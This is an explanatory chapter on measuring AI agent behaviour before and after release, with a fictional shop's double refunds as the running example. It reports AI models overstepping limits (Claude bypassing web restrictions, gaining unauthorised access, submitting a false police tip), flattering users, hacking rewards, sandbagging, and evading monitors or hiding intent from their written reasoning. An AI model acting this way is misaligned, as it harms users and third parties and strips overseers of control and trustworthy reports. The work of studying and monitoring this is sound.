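A sound test can still mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it by showing 12 models a mix of 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from and used the share of "evaluation" answers as a score.

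Li and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The researchers regard these figures as an upper limit, because a model may not make this distinction unless asked. The figures are an upper limit only if the models answer honestly, which the researchers did not test.

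Whether a model recognises a test matters only if recognition changes its behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its awareness of being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, who added or removed remarks about being tested in models' written reasoning. Both changes affected how often the models acted covertly. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely, but this is only a correlation.

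The effect is far from universal. In 2026, similar edits that added or removed mentions of testing in the written reasoning of eight open-weight models changed their answers on four benchmarks only slightly overall. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and editing its written reasoning would then miss the effect. Evaluators have no standard way to correct a safety score for this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

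Whether the model can detect that it is being tested probably matters little for the shop's double refund, because the failure looks like a mistake and not behavior the model would suppress during a test. It would matter more if the shop were testing whether the agent misleads customers about their rights. In either case, testers can avoid obvious clues, such as a customer called "Test User" with order number 0001.

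### Tasks from real conversations

One way to make tests more realistic is to build them from real conversations. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of this simulated traffic as a test, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and almost 100% of the tasks in traditional evaluations such as SWE-bench.

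These conversations come from OpenAI's own earlier models, which probably helps. Li and colleagues found that models could detect stylistic differences between model families even after the researchers regenerated the last several messages, so they recommend using conversations from the same family as the model under test.

The method also produces forecasts that OpenAI can check after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half between versions. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

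The simulation was less successful at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were closer than an assumption of no change from the previous model in 11 of 20 categories, and its average error by the researchers' chosen measure was no lower. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially, but assuming no change is bound to do badly in those. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce.

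Tools are the hardest part to simulate. For coding agents, OpenAI used a second language model to generate the tool results. At first, a discriminator comparing a simulated run with a real one misidentified the simulated run as real only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the second model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time and a database of earlier tool results. The shop's task is easier to simulate because a dummy payment system can follow the same rules as the real one.

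If the shop used its saved conversations in this way, it would still have to simulate the customer's reply to anything new the agent wrote. It would also miss the rarest failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Saved conversations won't include requests that customers will make only after a new feature appears, so some failures will first show up in live traffic.

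## Measuring behaviour in live traffic

The invented shop has now released its agent with the clearer timeout message. The tests used saved conversations and a dummy payment system, so the engineers still have to find out how the agent behaves with real customers.

### What users report

User feedback includes complaints, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and requests for a human. It can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, as it did in both Anthropic episodes. But users report only what they notice and mind. A customer who gets two refunds for one kettle has little reason to complain and may well give the agent a thumbs-up. Users may also give a thumbs-down when the agent rightly refuses a claim. Most users never rate anything, so the share of bad ratings can change just because different people are rating.

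### Grading live conversations

The shop can also use a model as a judge to grade conversations after they end, which engineers call online grading. Unlike a grader in a test set, this judge has no expected answer to compare with. The shop doesn't need a judge to find double refunds, because a short program can count the payments in its accounts. Since the true number is known to be 100 in 20,000 conversations, or 0.5%, the shop can use double refunds to check a judge's accuracy.

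Suppose the judge flags 90% of the double refunds (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations (its false positive rate).

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Double refund | 100 | 90 |
| No double refund | 19,900 | 398 |
| Total | 20,000 | 488 |

Only 18% of the flagged conversations contain a double refund, and the flagged share, 2.44%, is almost five times the true rate.

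If the judge's error rates are known, the shop can correct for them. Let *p* be the true rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. The flagged share *q* is then *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*, which rearranges to:

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

Here that gives (0.0244 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 0.5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests.

The correction works poorly for rare failures because it subtracts one small number from another of nearly the same size. If staff check 1,000 conversations that had no double refund and the judge flagged 20 of them, the 95% interval for the false positive rate is about 1.1% to 2.9%. The corrected estimate could then range from below zero to 1.5%. To narrow the margin of error on the false positive rate to 0.1 percentage points, staff would have to check about 75,000 conversations.

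Checking only the flagged conversations takes much less work. If staff read 200 of the 488 and confirm 37 double refunds, the flagged group contains about 90. Dividing by the recall of 90% gives an estimated total of 100, with a margin of about 30 either way. This method doesn't use the false positive rate, but it still needs the recall, which is hard to measure because the ten missed cases are among 19,512 unflagged conversations. Staff can find missed double refunds in the accounts. For a failure that leaves no such record, such as misleading customers about their rights, they would have to read a large random sample or plant known cases. Planted cases may be easier to detect than natural ones, as injected errors seem to be in failure attribution.

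### When the judge's error rates drift

A judge's error rates can change after the shop measures them. The true rate in this table is always 0.5%, and the estimates use the original error rates.

| Change in the judge | Flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 488 | 0.5% |
| False positive rate rises to 3% | 687 | 1.6% |
| False positive rate falls to 1.5% | 389 | Below zero |
| Recall falls to 70% | 468 | 0.4% |

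If the judge's false positive rate rises by one percentage point, double refunds appear to have tripled. A 20-point fall in recall distorts the estimate less, although the judge then misses 30 cases a day.

The judge's error rates can drift because the provider changes its model, someone edits its prompt, or the conversations change. After a sale, for example, more customers may return two items and rightly get two refunds, which the judge could mistake for double refunds. Rerunning the judge every day on a fixed set of labelled conversations detects changes in the judge itself. To detect errors caused by new kinds of conversation, staff have to keep labelling recent ones.

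Anthropic (2026) ran into the second problem when it let three outside research groups study Claude conversations that spring. The researchers wrote questions, which Claude answered for each conversation. Because of privacy protections, the researchers could see only the resulting categories and percentages, so they first tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations where they could check the answers. WildChat has more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations.

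### How reliable judges are

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, report that judges are promising at detecting explicit signs of reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut), but expect them to do less well when the signs are subtle. Their guide, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, advises checking judges' results against those of human readers.

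Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCompass*, tested their judge on TRAIL, a benchmark in which annotators marked the errors in each run. The judge scored 0.24 out of 1 on research tasks and 0.05 on coding tasks for correctly identifying both the location and the type of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, scored 0.18 and 0.05. When a newer model, GPT-5.4, read whole TRAIL traces in a 2026 test by Madvil and colleagues, most of the spans it flagged still did not match a marked error. Some of these mismatches may be real errors that the annotators missed. Kartik and colleagues say their system found such errors, though they work for FutureAGI, which sells it.

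A judge that scores overall quality well may still be poor at identifying specific errors. On the research tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's quality scores correlated at 0.74 with those of human annotators, compared with 0.43 for AgentCompass. But Claude scored only 0.05 for naming both the location and the type of an error. An operator who has validated a judge for tracking average quality should therefore validate it again before using it to count a particular failure.

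### Gradual rollouts and A/B tests

In an A/B test, software randomly assigns users to the old or the new version of the system and compares the results. Both versions run at the same time, so a holiday or a delivery strike affects both. A shop should assign customers rather than conversations, because a customer who starts two chats about the same complaint could otherwise get both versions.

In a gradual rollout, the new version first goes to a small share of users, which limits the harm from a bad release but delays its detection. With 5% of customers, the shop's new version would handle 1,000 conversations a day. If it issued double refunds twice as often as the old version, the expected number over three days would rise from 15 to 30. Three days of data would usually be enough to detect that change, but one day would not.

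If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both versions, its false positives cancel out on average but still add noise. Detecting a fall in double refunds from 0.5% to 0.2% takes about 6,000 conversations per version when the shop counts payments, but about 52,000 when it relies on the judge described above. The error rates may differ between versions, for example if the new one writes longer explanations that confuse the judge.

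The choice of metric matters even more. If the shop compared only customer ratings, a version that issued more double refunds might win.

### The sycophancy rollback of 2025

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

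OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

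Before release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and an A/B test suggested that the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the evaluations and the A/B test, despite the testers' impressions.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

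The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had been trained partly on thumbs ratings. A model trained to please users should do well on a measure of whether it pleases them, whatever else has changed. Testing on more users would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected this bias. OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

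OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to offer some updates first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

### OpenAI's goblins

Changes in how often a model uses particular words or discusses particular topics can reveal a problem that ratings miss. Counting words takes little compute and requires no judge, but an operator who tracks 5,000 words, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, should expect about 50 false alarms per comparison.

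OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such change back to the training process. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI searched for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

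Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found them concentrated among users who had chosen a personality setting called "Nerdy", which added a system prompt with the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT. An internet trend would have spread the mentions more evenly across ChatGPT's users.

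The prompt could explain why Nerdy replies were playful, but not why mentions of goblins were increasing from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training, so its engineers used Codex to compare replies generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the replies with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

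Comparing replies to the same task rules out the possibility that replies mentioning goblins scored higher only because they came from tasks that tended to earn high rewards. The replies could still have differed in other ways. For example, the reward might have favoured playfulness in general, and playful replies might have mentioned goblins more often. Replacing only the word "goblin" and scoring the reply again would be a more precise test, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

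The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. Reusing the model's own replies could have reinforced the habit, because some replies written during reinforcement learning became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a set of replies. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

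OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, which fits the explanation that the habit had spread through training. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit.

| Step in the investigation | Could an outsider do it? |
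|---|---|
| Count goblins over time | Yes, in stored replies |
| Compare personality settings | Partly, by sending the same prompts to each; the shares of all traffic need OpenAI's records |
| Compare reward scores | No |
| Track mentions during training | No |
| Search the fine-tuning data | No |
| Remove the reward and filter the data | No |
| Add an instruction against goblins | Yes, if the outsider writes the system prompt |

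An outsider could therefore have found the link to Nerdy and suppressed the symptom, but would probably have blamed the Nerdy prompt. Only OpenAI could find the reward signal and the examples in the fine-tuning data.

### Grouping conversations with Clio

Someone had to think of counting goblins. Clio, a system that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, looks for patterns that nobody has specified in advance. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

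1. A model summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It assigns each one to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
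4. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a short description.
5. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model removes any whose description contains private information.

Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and move down to thousands of narrow ones. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, so running it on a day of the shop's traffic would have cost about $10.

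In the main accuracy test, Clio sorted 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations into the right broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. These conversations were generated from a list of categories, so they probably fit into groups more neatly than real ones. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information left in the final groups.

Clio can find patterns that are not visible in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to discover a network of automated accounts generating keywords for search-engine spam, although none of their conversations broke the rules individually. The company also used Clio to check its safety classifiers, by looking for groups of conversations where their results differed from a separate model's ratings. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They had also wrongly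 flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

Clio would probably not find the shop's double refunds. It groups conversations by the summaries it generates, and a summary such as "customer wants a refund for a broken kettle" fits both single and double refunds. An analyst could have the model record how many refunds the agent issued, but they would have to suspect the problem first, and the model would make errors, as any judge does. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't suited to rare events and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Clio also analyses only the conversation, so it can't detect what happened in the shop's accounts.

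Clio's privacy protections can also fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private medical details from up to 65% of the artificial conversations they targeted in a local copy of Clio. The 2026 pilot had extra checks. According to Anthropic, staff reviewed every group by hand before sharing it with the outside researchers, and the data excluded business and API customers.

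### Searching transcripts with Docent

Engineers who have permission to read the conversations can start by searching them for keywords, but this misses a lot. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether models were refusing to do cybersecurity tasks, which would make their scores misleadingly low. They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few refusals. When they read the transcripts, they found others that contained none of these words, because models refuse in many different ways.

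Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models for such searches. An engineer might ask why an agent fails at a certain kind of task, and Docent reads a set of runs, groups the results and writes a report. According to Transluce, the engineer can then turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into detailed instructions for a model judge, label some runs by hand and apply the judge to the whole collection.

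*A framework for verifiable analysis of AI behavior* describes how Transluce used Docent to find cheating on SWE-rebench, a test of software repair, in about 15 minutes. A coding agent wrote a short program that selected 200 successful runs and had them scored for possible cheating. Searching successful runs makes sense because an agent that cheats effectively will pass the test.

In an example on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points lower than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench with the same harness. Analysis with Docent showed that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%. The researchers attributed the drop to these timeouts rather than weaker performance. That is plausible, but a model can also run out of time because it is stuck on a task it couldn't have solved anyway. Rerunning both models with a longer time limit would test the explanation.

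These examples show that Docent can find real problems quickly, but they don't show what share of problems it finds. To estimate that share, engineers would have to read a random sample of the runs that the judge cleared. They can check a report's claims using its record of which runs each step read, but Transluce warns that a step can cite only what it received directly. If one step summarises 50 runs and the next draws a conclusion from that summary, the second step can cite only the summary.

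Very long runs are hard to check even one at a time. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that turns such a run into an outline of the agent's activities, with links to the original text. The tool extracts recorded events, such as messages from the operator, with ordinary code and uses a model only to classify behaviour. This limits the model's errors to the parts of the outline that need judgement.

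### Recorded but unread

A complete record helps only once a person or program reviews it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes things Claude did on real websites during testing and internal work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

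In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the form's name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). A submitted form is easy to overlook in a trace because the tool call succeeds and produces no error. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

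Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator, and then found the fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

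It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed these in the second. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is only modest evidence that the search misses few. A search that caught half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. The four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, so the search might do worse on incidents of a different kind.

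The shop can avoid such delays for failures it already knows about. A few lines of code could alert an engineer as soon as a second refund goes out on the same order. For unknown failures, the shop can have someone read random conversations. At 20 conversations a day, the reader would see a double refund about once every ten days, and could miss it.

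## What a model's written reasoning shows

If the invented shop could read what its model wrote just before a second refund, it might find "The refund call timed out, so the customer hasn't been paid. I'll issue it again." Closing the case on the basis of that explanation would be premature, because a model can write a sensible reason for a refund it would have issued anyway.

### How a model comes to write it

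A model generates its reasoning token by token, like any other text. Because the reasoning stays in the model's input, it can influence the reply or tool call that follows.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that developers commonly fine-tune a model on long worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the resulting models try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The reward favours reasoning that helps the model reach a correct answer, whether or not that reasoning accurately describes the model's computation, although it often does.

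Users can often choose how much a model reasons. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) counts five or six effort settings for each size of GPT-5.6.

### Reasoning the task needs

A model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps of a calculation it can complete before it produces the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that on hard tasks the text therefore works as a kind of memory, so a reader can see some of what the model relied on. They call this opportunity fragile because changes in training or model design could remove it.

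Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task, according to a summary by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Suppose a customer returns three of seven discounted items that she paid for partly with a voucher. The model probably needs to work out the refund in writing, so a wrong subtotal would show where it made a mistake. But it could decide to retry a failed payment without writing anything, so any sentences before the retry might be commentary that played no part in the decision.

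Even incomplete reasoning can reveal things that actions don't. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to watch a stronger model, o3-mini, for cheating on coding tasks. One trick was to quit the tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

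### The hint test

To test faithfulness, researchers need to know a cause of the answer independently of what the model writes, so they plant one. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude's reasoning was on average about 1.4 times longer when it didn't mention the hint, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. The reasoning often went through the options one by one, as if Claude had reached the answer that way.

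The faithfulness rate has to allow for switches that happen by chance. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 300 of 1,000 questions, but also switches to that option on 60 of them when researchers ask again without a hint. The hint accounts for about 240 switches. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 75 cases, the faithfulness rate is 75 out of 240, or 31%, rather than the 25% that comes from dividing by all 300 switches.

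The result also depends on which text the researchers search and what they count as a mention. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for hint-related keywords. In 55.4% of cases the keywords appeared only in the reasoning, so someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence. Keyword matching is a generous criterion, though, because it counts a mention even when the model writes that it will ignore the hint and then follows it anyway.

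*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. It asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a coherent argument each time. The preliminary explanation is a bias towards "yes" or "no" that the arguments never mention. The rate was up to 13% for production models, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

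Claude's 0.04% on the paired questions is compatible with its earlier 25% on the hint test, because the hint test counts only cases in which a known factor changed the answer, while the paired questions include many that the model gets right. Paired questions also detect unfaithfulness only when it leads to a contradiction, so the true rate of unfaithfulness could be higher than 0.04%.

### Monitorability in current models

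For newer models, developers tend to report monitorability, which OpenAI defines as "the degree to which we can identify particular aspects of a model's actions". Monitorability differs from faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because its reasoning omits key factors. At the shop, for example, the model might correctly name the timeout in its reasoning but leave out the order's existing refund.

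*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) uses three kinds of test. An intervention test changes the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether a monitor can recognise the effect from the reasoning. A process test checks whether the monitor can tell how the model solved the problem, and an outcome-property test checks whether it can tell if the result has some property, such as a hidden flaw. The paper's score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. The judge in the previous section, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, would score 0.90 × 0.98, or 0.88. A monitor that flagged everything would score 0. The score does not account for how rare the behaviour is, so the judge would score 0.88 even though only 18% of its flags were correct.

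Intervention tests are noisy because some answers change by chance. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) releases most of its datasets, along with a method for filtering out cases dominated by noise.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored lower on monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Shorter reasoning doesn't seem to explain this, because the scores were significantly lower "across most output token lengths", according to the system card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

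Astra is also better at controlling what it writes while it reasons. Researchers measure this by giving a model instructions about its reasoning, such as to use only capital letters. A model that can follow them may also be able to keep incriminating details out of its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI called the low scores at the time good news for monitoring. Forkast puts the score at 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored even higher than Astra, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

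In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes evaded internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor, and the company has found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. A refund agent that makes an honest mistake hasn't been told to evade a monitor, so its reasoning is probably more informative than these results suggest. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

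### Cutting, editing and resampling the text

An engineer who controls the model can test whether a particular piece of reasoning affected what came next. Suppose the shop ran an open-weight model instead of using an API. Its engineers could take the reasoning from one double refund, cut it off after each sentence, and make the model act immediately, repeating this 200 times at each cutoff.

| Reasoning kept | Second refund requested |
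|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| "The refund call timed out." | 31% |
| + "The policy covers broken kettles." | 29% |
| + "A timed-out payment has not gone through." | 81% |
| + "I'll issue the refund again." | 98% |

The third sentence changed the rate. If the rate had been 98% with no reasoning, the whole passage would have been commentary on an answer the model had already reached. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study, "Reasoning Theater", which used probes on activations to show that models sometimes settle on an answer early and keep writing reasoning.

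Next, the engineers edit the third sentence to "A timed-out payment may have gone through." If the rate drops to 6%, the model was relying on what that sentence stated. But the model might respond oddly to a sentence it would never have written, or correct it without comment.

Resampling avoids this problem. The engineers go back to the end of the second sentence and let the model continue from there 200 times. Suppose that in 40 runs the model next writes that the payment may have gone through, and that 3 of those runs end in a second refund, compared with 130 of the other 160. Because every run had identical text up to that point and the next sentence was sampled at random, the difference is good evidence that the sentence affects whether the model issues a second refund. It doesn't show whether the effect comes from the sentence's meaning or its exact wording.

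If cutting or editing a sentence changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the sentence or may have found the same information elsewhere in the prompt. Another approach is to train the model to forget a reasoning step and see whether its prediction changes. *Lie to Me* describes this as a causal alternative to reading the text.

These tests don't explain why the model wrote the third sentence. In the earlier replay, a clearer timeout message led to fewer second refund requests, so the original message, "refund failed", is a likely source. The engineers can check by counting how often the sentence appears with each message.

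### How training changes what a model writes

If training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to change what it writes but not how it behaves. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

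If the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model did not openly mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80, so most of the drop in hacking terms must have come from the model writing less about each hack. A monitor that counted those terms would have shown a large improvement even though hacking had increased.

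After Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run. This is evidence that the penalty was the cause, though it is a single comparison. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A small amount of such training may do little harm. OpenAI also accidentally graded written reasoning while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have raised about deploying those models.

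Ordinary training can also make reasoning less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control their reasoning when they write it. Performance without written reasoning improved as the base model's perplexity fell, and also with some changes to model architecture. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. It is exp(−average ln *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4. Developers work to lower perplexity because it makes models better in general, so improving models this way also reduces visibility into their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover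 (2026) wants all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to performance without written reasoning in their models.

The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their reasoning. In March, OpenAI had reported that control fell quickly with more post-training, so the effect seems to depend on the kind of training. METR (2026) fine-tuned models to follow instructions about their reasoning, and the models' compliance on a different benchmark rose by 5.9% on average, or 5.0% excluding an instruction type that was very similar in the training and the benchmark. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

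Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, which requires neither labelled examples nor a monitor. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through earlier training, and monitorability improved in all three. With other models, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses. However, the reward doesn't guarantee that the reasoning explains why the model acted. For example, "I'll issue the refund again" predicts a second refund but doesn't give the reason for it.

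### Summaries and withheld reasoning

The invented shop can run few of these tests because its provider returns only a summary of the reasoning or nothing. Providers have a commercial reason to withhold the full text, since competitors can train their own models on it, a practice called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* also presents protecting exact reasoning as a cybersecurity issue.

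| What the operator gets | What it can diagnose | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and control of the model | Misread facts, wrong intermediate results, and which sentences affected the action | Causes that the model never wrote down |
| Full reasoning only | Misread facts and wrong intermediate results | Whether the text affected the action |
| A summary | The general plan and some stated assumptions | Whether a missing detail was absent from the reasoning or only from the summary |
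| Nothing | Which changes to the input alter the action | What the model wrote before acting |

When a second model summarizes a model's reasoning, it adds its own errors to those of the first. Suppose a shop sees only the summary "The agent retried the refund after a timeout". The full text may have contained a false assumption that the payment had failed, or a correct warning that the agent then ignored. These problems need different fixes, and the shop can't tell from the summary which one it has. Editing the summary wouldn't show which either, because the agent never used that text.

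Some APIs return a thought signature, an encrypted token that stands for the reasoning. The harness sends it back with the next request so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Google Cloud returns an error if the signature is missing from certain conversations. The shop can't read the signature but should store it with the trace, because a replay without it may not give the model the same input.

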